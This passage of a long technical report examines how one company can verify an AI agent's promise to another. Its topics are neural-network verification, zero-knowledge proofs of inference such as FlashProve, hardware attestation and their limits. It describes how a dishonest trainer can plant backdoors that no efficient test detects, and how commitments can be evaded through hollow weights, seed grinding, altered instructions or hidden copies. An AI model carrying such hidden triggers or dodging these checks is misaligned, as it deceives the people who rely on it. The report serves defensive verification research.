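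Dishonest companies are more likely than honest ones to ask for the weaker version. Suppose 90% of companies are honest and a fifth of those ask because of the cost, while all the dishonest companies ask. Then 10 of every 28 requests, or 36%, come from dishonest companies, so B should refuse. Cheaper proofs would help B because fewer honest companies would need to ask.

A could also weaken the specification without mentioning it. In 12 of CLEVER's flawed references, a missing pair of parentheses changed the meaning. AlphaProof Code's theorems rest on about 26,000 trusted lines, and a misplaced parenthesis there would be hard to find and easy to pass off as an accident.

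### What would narrow the gap

B can test a specification by breaking the program on purpose. If B deletes the line that sends the file and the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't require A to send anything. Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that automates this by making random changes to code and rerunning the verifier. It rediscovered the gap in IronFleet's specification after an average of 18 to about 8,000 attempts, depending on the function.

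To catch vacuous theorems, B can demand an example that satisfies all the assumptions at once. Nobody could supply one for 3ˣ = 5 in the natural numbers, or for a file that arrives before noon under the 12:30 rule. Sosso and colleagues similarly recommend that anyone comparing two specifications produce a program that provably meets each.

A second model can catch many of the remaining errors. Together, GPT-5.4 and Kimi flagged 77 of CLEVER's 81 flawed problems and wrongly flagged only eight of the 80 sound ones. However, Tolmach and Klaus cite a study of specifications for Rust programs in which AI judges missed a quarter of the failures. Models that share a blind spot would also miss the same errors.

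A fixed translator should produce the description of the program, rather than a model reading the code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) uses tools that convert cryptographic code from Rust into Lean by fixed rules, takes the specifications from shared libraries, and leaves only the proofs to AI. Correcting a mistake in a translation rule fixes the translation of every program that uses that rule. Lean also has several independently written kernels for checking proofs, and if they disagree on a proof, at least one of them has a bug.

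Companies could also share the work of reviewing standard promises. In *Updates*, GasStationManager describes a registry of AI-written proofs that checks each proof against a separate file of theorem statements and lets human experts approve the statements. A marketplace for agents could keep a similar registry and pay people to find breaches that the theorems allow. Even with a reviewed entry for "I will not pass on your data", the two companies would still have to negotiate a new list of permitted facts for each dataset.

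## What can be proved about a trained neural network

Suppose A and B have agreed on a specification that neither can exploit. If a learned agent will carry out A's promise, someone still has to prove that its weights meet the specification. The proofs by Claude and AlphaProof Code cover ordinary code, not weights. Proofs about weights belong to a separate field, neural network verification, whose researchers have compared their tools in a yearly competition since 2020. The tools can now prove some facts about small networks in seconds but cannot yet handle a whole language model.

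### Bounds, layers and splits

A verifier takes a network, a region of inputs, and a property that should hold for every input in the region. Most networks consist of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by its weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0.

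The following network has two ReLU neurons. It varies an example that Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) use in *Reluplex*.

```
h1 = max(0, x)
h2 = max(0, -x)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose x measures how B's file compares with the agreed size, from −1 (far too small) to 1 (far too large), and A's agent sends its own file whenever y is below 1.5. B wants a proof that the agent sends its file for every x in this range.

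The simplest method computes an interval for each value, layer by layer. Since x lies between −1 and 1, h1 and h2 each lie between 0 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5, because the method doesn't use the fact that h1 and h2 depend on the same x and so can never both be positive.

The verifier can then split the region at x = 0. If x is between 0 and 1, then h2 is 0 and y is at most 1. If x is between −1 and 0, then h1 is 0 and y is again at most 1. Together the two cases prove the property.

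A better bound makes the split unnecessary. On this region, h1 is never more than (x + 1)/2, and h2 is never more than (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two lines, x cancels and y is at most 1. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) explain in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* that this method, called CROWN, tracks how every value depends on the original input. The leading tools start with such lines, adjust their slopes to tighten the bounds, and split neurons only where they are still too loose.

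Loose bounds get worse with depth. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used plain intervals for some of the intermediate bounds in a few networks and compared the final bounds with CROWN's. The two sets of bounds differed by up to about 6 in a four-layer network and by almost 800 in a six-layer one. Memory is another limit. The verifier needed nearly 27 gigabytes for a network with one very wide hidden layer, whose weights took up 4 gigabytes. Dividing the work between two processors halved the memory each needed, but it relied on the plain intervals that loosened the bounds in deeper networks.

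### What NP-completeness means here

Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed counterexample by running the network on it. But no known method for deciding whether a counterexample exists is fast on every network, where "fast" means that the time grows only as a polynomial in the size of the problem. Such a method could also be used to solve thousands of other hard problems fast.

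The obvious method is to split every neuron into its two cases, which gives a network with 300 ReLUs 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Although the problem is NP-complete, a verifier doesn't necessarily have to go through them all, and a particular network may be easy. Katz and colleagues studied 45 networks of this size, prototypes for a version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Their solver could ignore many of the ReLUs, but some of their checks still took days or never finished. In the 2026 competition, three tools settled all 186 checks on these networks within a limit of about two minutes per check.

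The result also implies that, unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most specialists doubt, some networks satisfy their specification but have no short proof in any system that B could check quickly. A can try to avoid such networks by training its agent to be easy to verify, much as Omohundro recommends for code.

### The 2026 records

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The table shows results for some of the networks. They are from the winner, α,β-CROWN, except where the table names another tool.

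| Network | Parameters | Property | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | A safety condition holds in every state the system can be in | 6 proved and 6 refuted, of 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | For example, no "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close and on a collision course | 139 proved and 47 refuted, of 186 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label stays the same if no pixel value changes by more than 1/255 of its range | 123 proved, of 200 (ACT: 200) |
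| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The label stays the same under small pixel changes | 127 proved and 33 refuted, of 200 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | The label stays the same under small changes to some or all of 150,528 pixel values | 18 proved, of 18 |

VGG16 is the largest network in the competition. The tools had six hours for its 18 properties, an average of 20 minutes per property. This benchmark dates from 2022, and although the tools have improved since then, the competition has not moved on to larger networks.

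The vision transformers are closer to today's language models, but they are far smaller than VGG16. They have two or three layers, and the benchmark's designers simplified them to make verification feasible. The winner proved 62% of the 200 properties, with 100 seconds for each. ACT reported proofs of all 200, but it also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks. The designers had removed most of the cases with known counterexamples, so this benchmark would rarely expose a tool that wrongly approved a network.

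DeepSeek's Prover-V2, with 671 billion parameters, is about 4,900 times the size of VGG16 and nearly 9 million times the size of the larger vision transformer. A language model also runs once for every token it writes, while an image classifier runs once per picture. If A's agent reasons for 10,000 tokens before it decides, a verifier has to carry its bounds through 10,000 runs, each of which depends on the ones before.

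B also needs a reason to trust the verifier. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, and the winner gave one. Many tools also treat the network as if it computed with exact real numbers, but hardware rounds them, and a dishonest company could look for inputs where the rounding matters. The organisers hope eventually to require every tool to output a proof that a separate program can check. Until then, B would have to run a verifier itself and trust its code.

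AI systems may speed up progress on these tools, as they have on proofs about code. Vibecheck, built with Claude Code in two months, was the runner-up in 2026. It settled 3,108 properties, and the winner settled 3,164.

### Stability is different from keeping a promise

Most of these theorems concern stability, meaning that a small change to the input doesn't change the output. This is close to what people want when the input is a picture of a cat, because somebody has already labelled the picture and a slightly noisier version still shows a cat.

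For the dataset swap, the matching theorem would be that A's agent still decides to send its file after small changes to one particular message from B. An agent that always withholds its file is also stable under such changes, so stability alone is not evidence of honesty. Even if B has seen the agent send the file after that message, the theorem covers only inputs close to it, so it doesn't prove that the agent will keep its promise for every message B might send.

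Closeness is also a poor guide to meaning in text. Adding "not" to "the file has arrived" should change what the agent does, but completely rewording the sentence while keeping its meaning should not.

The safeNLP benchmark tests properties that are closer to meaning. One of its two networks recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. For each such question, the benchmark's designers generated paraphrases, used a language model to turn each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. The verifier then had to show that a classifier with about 4,000 parameters gave the right answer everywhere in the box. The winner proved 418 of the 1,080 properties and refuted the other 662. A refutation may involve a point in the box that matches no real sentence. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers,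 so a new paraphrase could also fall outside the box.

### Attempts on language models

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied verification to GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters, and believe theirs is the first end-to-end result reported at that size. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and their regions are tiny, letting each number shift by at most 0.002. They estimate that shifts of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7% of the distance to the nearest other token. Each region therefore contains only one real message, which B could check by running the model on it.

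The method is more useful for testing explanations of how a model works. Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens. Earlier research had assigned two heads in GPT-2 the same role, detecting repeated names. Under shifts of up to 0.0005, Zhang and colleagues could certify that one head kept attending to the same token in all 60 test sentences, but they could certify this for the other head in only one sentence. For results that cover several layers, the method estimates the error by sampling and adds a safety margin, which is weaker than a full proof. Each example took about 45 minutes on a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters.

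In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) use larger regions, built from real synonyms, but they verify the model one layer at a time because the tools can't yet handle the whole model. They hope to combine the results by showing that every output of one block falls inside the region already verified for the next. For one layer of GPT-2, the region they could verify was about five times too small for this.

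They also report that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of cases. Better tools would not solve this problem, because a verifier can't prove that a prediction is stable when it isn't. If A's agent is similarly sensitive to wording, A will have to retrain it before anyone can prove that its predictions are stable.

Other researchers verify a small part of a model's behaviour. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) checks the part of a GPT-2-scale model that closes quotation marks. The check covers three connections and 1,280 prompts, and it required replacing some attention heads with short programs. The paper presents this as a way to verify claims about circuits, the small groups of components that perform a task, but not yet as a way to verify whole language models.

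### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Knowing how a network works can shorten a proof about it. Gross and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that read K numbers and output the largest. They wanted to prove a lower bound on how often the network is right.

Suppose the network takes K = 4 numbers, each with 64 possible values. The simplest proof runs the network on all 64⁴ inputs, or about 17 million, and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, but each extra number multiplies the work by 64. A shorter proof uses an explanation of the network, for example that it attends most to the largest number and then copies it to the output. The proof can then treat many inputs as one case and check only the hardest input in each case. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes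 a program that takes the weights and the explanation and computes the lowest accuracy consistent with both.

A shorter proof usually gives a weaker guarantee. An explanation leaves out many small, irregular numbers in the weights, and the proof has to assume that they have the worst possible effect. Gross and colleagues found some evidence that a better understanding of the network gives shorter proofs, and that a more faithful explanation gives a tighter bound. But the effects of these omitted numbers add up through the network, which they consider a key obstacle.

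Suppose 100 parts of a network each have an unexplained error of 0.1, which may be positive or negative. If the signs are random, the total error is typically around 1. A proof has to allow for all 100 errors having the same sign, which gives a total of 10. If the agent's decision has a margin of 3, the errors almost certainly won't change it, but the proof fails.

Gross and colleagues studied one-layer, attention-only networks that find the largest of several numbers. Even for these networks, they could do little to shorten the part of the proof about how the network turns the number it attends to into an answer. A language model has dozens of layers and does far more, so a similar proof would have to explain nearly everything in the model that affects the promise.

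### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest asking what typically happens instead of what happens in the worst case. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit founded by FairBot co-inventor Paul Christiano, has developed this idea since 2022. It calls such reasoning a heuristic argument. Someone making such an argument assumes that quantities are independent until somebody points out a connection between them, then revises the estimate.

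Suppose A's agent withholds its file only if two internal signals are both on, and each is on for one message in 1,000. From these facts alone, B can prove only that the agent withholds the file for at most one message in 1,000. A heuristic argument multiplies the two rates, assuming the signals are independent, and gives an estimate of one in a million. If B then discovers that both signals respond to the same phrase, the estimate rises, perhaps to one in 1,000.

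Such an estimate could work for much larger networks than proof can, because random errors mostly cancel. But nobody has a general method for making one reliably for a large model. The estimate is also less reliable when the partner is dishonest, because it is wrong when B misses a connection, and a company that trains its own agent can create a hidden one on purpose.

Statistical bounds have the same weakness. If B draws 10,000 messages at random and the agent sends its file after every one, B can be 95% confident that the agent withholds the file after fewer than about 0.03% of such messages. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) develops bounds for unsafe outputs that are too rare for ordinary sampling. From such a bound, B can learn how often the agent fails on messages drawn from a known source, but little about how it responds to one phrase that A chose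 in advance and kept secret.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a network misbehave when its input contains a secret trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can hide a backdoor from every efficient test. The paper gives two constructions, which hide the backdoor from different kinds of buyer.

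The first hides it from a buyer who can only run the network. It uses a digital signature scheme, in which the owner of a private key can sign messages and anyone with the public key can check the signatures. A adds a component to its agent that looks for a valid signature in small details of the input, such as the last digits of some numbers. The agent withholds the file if it finds one and otherwise behaves exactly as before. To find the trigger by testing, B would have to forge a signature, which it can't do in any realistic amount of time if the scheme is secure. But B might notice the added component if it can read the weights.

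The second construction also hides the backdoor from a buyer who has the weights, the architecture and the training data. It applies to a simple kind of learning in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only what comes after it. An honest trainer draws these numbers from a bell curve. A dishonest trainer draws them from a distribution that looks the same but has a secret pattern along one direction, and can later use that pattern to change the network's answer by slightly altering the input. The dishonest trainer otherwise follows the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. To tell the two distributions apart, the buyer would have to solve a problem called continuous learning with errors. Cryptographers believe this problem is hard because a solution would also solve hard problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

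A valid proof would still protect B. If a theorem shows that the agent sends its file for every input in a region, that region contains no trigger, however well A has hidden one elsewhere. But the proof is hard to find. Suppose B had a fast program that read only the weights and found such proofs for most honest networks. It would never find one for a network with a backdoor, because the theorem would be false, so B could use it to detect backdoors. Goldwasser and colleagues have shown that such detection is impossible for these networks if their assumptions hold. In that case, B's program must fail for almost all the honest networks too.

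This argument doesn't rule out a proof supplied by A, since A knows things about the training that the weights don't reveal. It also doesn't apply directly to language models, because the second construction relies on random numbers that training doesn't change, while training a language model changes all its layers. The result gives buyers of language models reason to worry that reading every weight may not be enough, but no theorem yet shows this.

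Researchers have proposed several defences. The most direct is to take away A's control of the random numbers. B could help choose them, and A could then prove that it ran the agreed training with those numbers. That proof requires evidence about which computation took place.

Another defence, which Goldwasser worked on with other colleagues in 2024, removes the effect of a backdoor without finding it. Suppose a network should triple any number it is given, and 7 might be a trigger. B picks a random number, say 20, and asks the network about 27 and 20. B then subtracts the second answer, 60, from the first, 81, to get 21, the answer for 7, without ever giving the network 7 itself. This works when the correct answers follow a simple algebraic pattern, but the answers to a question like "should I send this file?" don't.

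The Alignment Research Center has studied an easier problem, in which B only has to judge whether a given input is the trigger. If the network's normal behaviour is simple enough to learn from examples, B can train a fresh network on its answers and flag any input on which the two networks give different answers. The group also showed that, under stronger cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defence of this kind works for every program of reasonable size. Copying a large language model this way takes a lot of compute, and two honestly trained copies would differ often enough to cause many false alarms.

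### The best case for proof

The most encouraging results are about small networks with few inputs. The collision-avoidance networks take five numbers, such as the speed and course of nearby aircraft. Some theorems about them cover broad regions of possible encounters, not just small changes to one example. A statement such as "The network never reports 'clear of conflict' when an aircraft is close and on a collision course" has the same form as a promise. The safety certificates for controllers go further, because they cover every state within fixed limits and include a model of how the system moves.

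People can also train networks to be easier to verify. Ladner and Althoff did this for a sparse autoencoder, an extra network attached to a language model to translate its internal signals into readable features. Training with verification in mind reduced the error they had to allow for by about 90%. For larger tasks, such training can greatly reduce accuracy. Ordinary image classifiers correctly label more than 95% of the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories. Ladner and colleagues include some of the best classifiers trained for provable stability. One labels 83.5% correctly, and verification shows that 66% keep the correct label when pixel values change by up to 2/255 of their range. For a comparable classifier and changes of up to 8/255, the figures are 57% and 35%. Few companies would accept a similar loss of ability in a negotiating agent in return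 for a proof.

A company could limit the loss by keeping its large model and giving the final decision to a small network. The large model would negotiate in English. The small one would receive perhaps five numbers, such as the time and whether the hash matches, and decide whether to send the file. Existing tools could probably prove that the small network keeps a promise for every combination of those numbers. *Spec2Weights* (2026) describes language models that write small networks directly from a specification, each with a certificate of the inputs on which it is exact. On other inputs the network can fail without warning, so it needs a guard that first checks whether the certificate covers the input.

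This is the third view with a small network in place of the escrow program. It would be worth doing if the decision needed a learned judgement about a few measurements, such as whether a pattern of network delays looks like an attack. For a simple rule like "both files have arrived", ordinary code is easier to write and verify. In either case, the proof would not cover how the large model produces the five numbers.

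### An experiment that would settle more

The test that would satisfy sceptics needs a full-sized language model, but a smaller version could come first. An independent laboratory would train 100 transformers, each with at least a billion parameters, to carry out a simple exchange, and skilled attackers would secretly plant backdoors in half of them. The promise would have to cover a huge number of real messages, such as the roughly 10³⁰ texts made by choosing one of four wordings for each of 50 phrases. The honest trainers could supply any proof or training record, and a small independent program would check the proofs.

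The sceptics' argument about weights would be much weaker if the verifiers certified at least 40 of the 50 honest models and none of the others, and if the models could still negotiate about as well as ordinary ones. The remaining question would be whether the method worked for models hundreds of times larger. If the verifiers could certify only models that had lost most of their ability, companies would have reason to avoid putting promises in the weights.

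An impossibility theorem could also settle part of the dispute. If someone extended the second construction of Goldwasser and colleagues to transformers with ordinary training, B could no longer hope to find proofs from the weights alone. Mutual proof between learned agents would then depend on what each company could prove about how it trained its model.

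## Showing that the model inspected is the model that runs

Even if B had a perfect proof about the weights it inspected at eleven o'clock, it would need evidence that A's servers used those weights at noon. Cryptography or special hardware can provide this evidence, but it only shows which model answered, not what that model will do.

### Commit, run, prove, check

The cryptographic method has four steps:

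1. *Commit.* A publishes a fingerprint c of its agent's weights. One way to compute it is to cut the weights into pieces, hash each piece, and then hash the hashes in pairs until only one is left. Changing any weight changes c.
2. *Run.* The agent reads a message x from B and writes its answer y in the usual way.
3. *Prove.* A computes a proof of the statement "there are weights W with fingerprint c, and the network with weights W turns x into y".
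4. *Check.* B runs a short program on c, x, y and the proof, and the program accepts or rejects.

The proof is zero-knowledge, so B learns nothing about W except that the statement is true. A can therefore keep its weights secret from a competitor.

*NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) splits the third step by layer. Each layer of a network passes a list of numbers to the next. A publishes a hash of each list and proves that each layer, using weights that belong to c, turns the list behind its input hash into the list behind its output hash. B checks every proof and confirms that each layer's output hash is the next layer's input hash. Wang calculates that a false answer from a 32-layer network passes with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁷ if the underlying cryptography is secure.

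B's check takes much less work than running the model because a random test can expose errors without repeating the whole computation. Suppose A claims that multiplying two tables of numbers, U and V, gives a third table, T, where each table has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Repeating the multiplication takes a billion steps. B can instead pick a random list r of 1,000 numbers and compare U(Vr) with Tr, which takes three million steps. If B picks each number from a trillion possibilities, a wrong T passes at most one time in a trillion. Proof systems for language models use more elaborate tests of this kind, which also hide the tables. They usually derive the random numbers by hashing what A has already written, so that A can't choose convenient ones and B doesn't have to be online.

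### FlashProve

In November 2026 a team from Anthropic and several universities released a prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a defence against secretly swapping the model or tampering with its replies. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model with 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for each token. The figures below come from Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) and Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026).

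| Step | Cost |
|---|---|
| Committing to the weights | 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving | About 110 tokens per second on one H100 chip, for a batch of 24 requests |
| GPU time compared with ordinary use | About 72 times as much, or 94 times at the heaviest load tested |
| Size of a proof | 18.78 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
| Checking a proof | 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, 21 seconds on one |

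Proofs of this kind have become much faster in two years. *Towards Secure and Private AI* (2024) reports that zkLLM, the leading system in 2024, took roughly 15 minutes for a model with 13 billion parameters reading 2,048 tokens, or about 2.3 tokens per second. FlashProve is nearly 50 times as fast on Maverick, which has 30 times as many parameters, though it used a newer chip. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only earlier proof for Maverick took 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens. At FlashProve's speed, 1,000 tokens take nine seconds.

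Some of the gain comes from proving the answer after the model has finished writing it. A model writes one token at a time, but a single pass over the finished text can check that each token is the one the model would have produced. *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea for two smaller models, GPT-2 and Gemma 3. It proves about 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and about 86 for Gemma 3, and checking takes between 1 and 3.7 seconds.

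The swap needs a proof of only one decision, so an overhead of 70 to 95 times is affordable, though it would be far too expensive for a company that had to prove every reply its models give. FlashProve proves a single request at about 17 tokens per second, so 1,024 tokens take about a minute. If an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the proof costs about five cents.

The length limit is a bigger obstacle. FlashProve handles at most 1,024 tokens per request, or around 750 English words, and an agent that reads a contract and a long exchange of messages needs many times that. A could give its agent a one-page summary for the final decision, but the proof would then cover only that last step, and B would have to trust the summary. Longer windows may come soon. Attestable, a company launched in August, reports early results with a window of 16,000 tokens, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over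 inference*.

FlashProve's proofs also cover a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, while commercial services use floating-point numbers, which round differently. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that the two versions can choose different words when two candidates are nearly tied, which would leave an honest company unable to prove its own answer. For one short decision, A could avoid this problem by running the whole-number version and acting on its output.

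Claude helped build the system, and Claude's choices can be hard to audit, so the team proved the main security guarantees in Lean. The theorems show that, under the protocol, an honest prover can always convince the checker, a false statement almost never passes, and the proof reveals nothing about the weights. The system has a slow checker written in Lean, and a Lean proof shows that it accepts only statements the security theorem covers. A second checker, written in C++ for everyday use, agreed with the Lean checker on every test proof.

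Pogorelec reports that Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the Lean protocol and the running code match, so somebody has to compare them by hand. None of the program that produces the proofs is formally verified. This matters more to A than to B, because the checker should reject a proof if the program makes a calculation mistake, but a proof that fails to hide the weights properly could still pass and leak them.

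### Cheaper checks can miss a single word

If B had a copy of A's model, it could also rerun the model and compare the answers. The answers usually don't match exactly even when A is honest, because small rounding differences change the text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which a model run 1,000 times on the same prompt, with no deliberate randomness, gave 80 different answers.

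A method called Token-DiFR allows for such differences. A language model gives each possible next token a score, and many services then add random noise to the scores and pick the token with the highest total. If A and B agree on the seed that generates the noise, B's copy should nearly always pick the same token as A's. In tests, more than 98% of tokens matched. Where they differ, B measures how far the score of A's token falls below the highest score, and averages the gap over many tokens. The method adds no overhead for A. Within 300 tokens, it could distinguish a model from a version compressed to 4-bit weights almost perfectly.

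This guarantee is statistical, and the checker needs a trusted copy of the model, which A might give to an auditor but probably not to B. Karvonen and colleagues note that a single token rarely carries enough information for a reliable verdict. If the honest agent was almost undecided between sending and withholding, A could change the one word that states the choice, and the difference would look like noise.

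Song's system has a similar weakness, although it uses zero-knowledge proofs. FlashProve-Next, an independent project that follows Anthropic's, runs the model in its normal floating-point form and proves only a random sample of the computation. Its default setting aims to catch anyone who skips at least half the work. If half the work is bad, the chance that 105 random samples all miss it is 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even if A tries 2⁶⁴ times, its chance of ever passing is at most 2⁻⁴¹, about one in two trillion. Catching someone who skips only a tenth of the work takes 691 samples.

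Song says that the system doesn't prevent A from making small changes to the output after running the full computation. This may not matter to customers who suspect they are getting a cheaper model than they paid for, because a cheaper model changes nearly every step. In the swap, however, the deal can depend on whether one word is "send" or "withhold". B would therefore want a complete proof of that decision, even if a sampled proof was good enough for the rest of the negotiation.

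### Asking the chip

Confidential computing is the hardware alternative. Some processors can run a program in memory that even the server's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. When the program starts, the chip computes a hash of it. In an exchange called remote attestation, B sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs a message containing this number and the hash, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. B checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the program it inspected, and uses the random number to confirm that the message is not an old one. If the program also checks the fingerprint of the weights it loads, the attestation covers the model too.

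The main advantage of attested servers is speed. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which the protection reduced throughput by 2.9% when the chip served 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it served one. The attested program is not limited to 1,024 tokens and can include the code around the model. By the end of 2025, Apple, Google and Meta had announced AI services that process users' private data on attested servers.

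In return, B has to trust the manufacturer's keys, the chip's firmware and the chip's resistance to leaks. Attackers have broken such protections several times. In 2018 researchers used an attack called Foreshadow to extract attestation keys from Intel processors, and anyone with such a key can sign a false attestation. In 2025 another team recovered attestation keys from an up-to-date Intel server by attaching less than $1,000 worth of equipment to its memory. That attack required physical access to the machine. Manufacturers often exclude physical attacks from their guarantees, but B can't ignore them because A owns its servers and so has physical access to them.

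The companies could rent a machine in a data centre that neither controls, but they would have to trust its operator. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a design that never relies on signing keys alone. It records network traffic as evidence, which separate, isolated machines evaluate. A very small trusted part handles tasks such as hashing and comparing.

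In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography. They named no algorithms, but if the weaknesses affect the signatures that chips use, an attacker might be able to forge attestations. FlashProve relies on hash functions instead, and Razzaq reports that Anthropic expects it to withstand quantum computers as well. NanoZK relies on a mathematical problem that a large quantum computer could solve.

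Attestation is best suited to the escrow program. Its few hundred lines fit easily inside a protected area, both companies have read them, and nobody needs to update them during the deal. Attestation is less useful for an agent, because B may still not understand the agent's network.

### Which model answered, not what it will do

Suppose A's agent decides to withhold the file. A can use FlashProve to correctly prove that the committed model made this decision, but B has still lost its dataset. The proof also arrives about a minute after the decision, so B can't use it alone to decide in advance whether to send the dataset.

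The fingerprint could belong to any weights. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows how a company can advertise a large model but commit to weights that make most of it do nothing. For example, some layers can pass their input through unchanged, so that a much smaller model inside the large one computes every answer. The company's proofs are all still valid, because they only tie the answers to the committed weights. So B, or an auditor B trusts, has to check that c is the fingerprint of the weights it inspected, because otherwise the proof may connect the noon agent to a model nobody has examined.

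Randomness gives A another way to cheat. Suppose its agent has a 90% chance of sending, and A may choose the random seed. If A tries 20 seeds, it has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of getting at least one decision to withhold, and it can prove that run. To prevent this, the companies must fix the seed beforehand, perhaps by combining a number from each, or have the agent always choose its highest-scoring token.

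The proof also covers only the text the agent writes. It may establish that the agent wrote the command to send the file, but ordinary code on A's server has to carry out the command, and A could delete that code without invalidating the proof. B could protect itself by requiring the transfer to go through an escrow.

Identity proofs are most useful when combined with evidence about behaviour. If an independent tester has put the model with fingerprint c through 10,000 mock swaps, A can prove that the model it uses in the market is the one that was tested. Constantin lists this among the uses Anthropic has in mind for evaluators. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page about a workshop on AI verification, developers also have a reason to want such proofs, because the proofs could reveal an insider who tampered with a model.

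These proofs also remove an obstacle to cooperation by simulation, which seemed to require a copy of a competitor's weights. With FlashProve, A could run its own agent on the message B specifies and return the answer with a proof. Oesterheld's program with ε = 0.05 produces a chain of 20 runs on average. Proving them one at a time would take about 20 minutes if each run fits into 1,024 tokens. The companies would still need a proof or attestation for the few lines of code that draw the random number and start the next run.

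### What A can change after the inspection

An agent consists of more than weights, and A can change any part of it between eleven and noon, or at any time during the years covered by its promise not to resell B's data.

| What A does | Does a commitment to the weights reveal it? | What else B needs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tunes or replaces the model | Yes, as soon as B demands a proof for an answer | New evidence about the new model's behaviour |
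| Changes the agent's instructions | Only if B sees the whole input | A commitment to the instructions |
| Edits the agent's memory | Only if B sees the whole input | A chain of commitments from one turn to the next |
| Feeds the agent false results from a tool | No | A source of information that A does not control |
| Runs a different model or extra copies elsewhere | No | Control over what the other models can do, or a full account of A's computers |

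Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually on new examples. It changes the weights, so A can no longer produce proofs under the old fingerprint. The commitment therefore reveals even the smallest update, but it doesn't show whether the update is harmless or teaches the agent to cheat. Companies update their models often, and for good reasons. A new commitment to a model like Maverick takes 39 minutes, but the evidence about the old model's behaviour, which may have taken months to gather, no longer applies. Similarly, a change to seL4 can invalidate its proofs.

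A could use a zero-knowledge proof of training to show that its new weights came from the old ones by an agreed method. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) addresses such proofs for large language models. A proof of this kind would rule out some ways of planting a backdoor, but even honest training can change how an agent treats its promises, so B would still want to test the updated model.

Changing the instructions is easier than retraining and leaves the weights unchanged. A only has to add the sentence "withhold the file if the other company is a competitor". In FlashProve the checker needs the input, so B would notice the sentence if the proof covered all the instructions. But the instructions may also contain legitimate secrets, such as the lowest price A would accept.

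Song's design lets A commit to the instructions while keeping them hidden. The fingerprint covers the weights, the hidden instructions and the rule for choosing tokens. Each turn of the conversation also produces a new hash, computed from the previous hash, the request, the answer and the hidden history. If A edits the agent's memory between turns, the next proof fails. B has to keep the latest hash, because otherwise A could drop the later turns and continue from an earlier point in the conversation.

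B then knows that the instructions have not changed, but not what they are. An agent instructed to cheat from the beginning would still pass this check. To rule that out, B would need a further proof about the hidden text, or an auditor who has read it.

These additions still require a lot of computation. Song's prototype needed about 570 seconds to prove an answer that a model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote in 5.5 seconds, roughly 103 times as long. Song therefore suggests proving about 1% of answers, selected at random after the company has committed to all of them, which would about double the cost of running the service. A 1% chance of exposure can deter a company that makes thousands of small deals and would lose them all if caught. But in the single swap, B needs a more than 50% chance of exposing a cheat.

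No commitment guarantees that the information an agent reads from outside is true. Song explicitly excludes the results of external tools. A could still cheat by setting its server's clock fast and then proving every step of the model's reasoning from the wrong time. B can prevent this by requiring signed timestamps from a clock that A does not run.

### Copies on other servers

A can run the inspected agent exactly as promised while using a second agent to sell B's data, and every proof from the first agent will still be valid. Song's system proves only that A holds a record of a correct computation. It doesn't show which chip performed the computation, so B can't tell from the proof how many machines were involved.

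For some promises, B can make any other agents A runs harmless. Suppose they agree that only the inspected model may approve payments from a shared account. The bank can require a proof under fingerprint c with each approval. No other model can produce that proof, so no other model can approve a payment. B can apply the same rule to any action that passes through a system A does not control.

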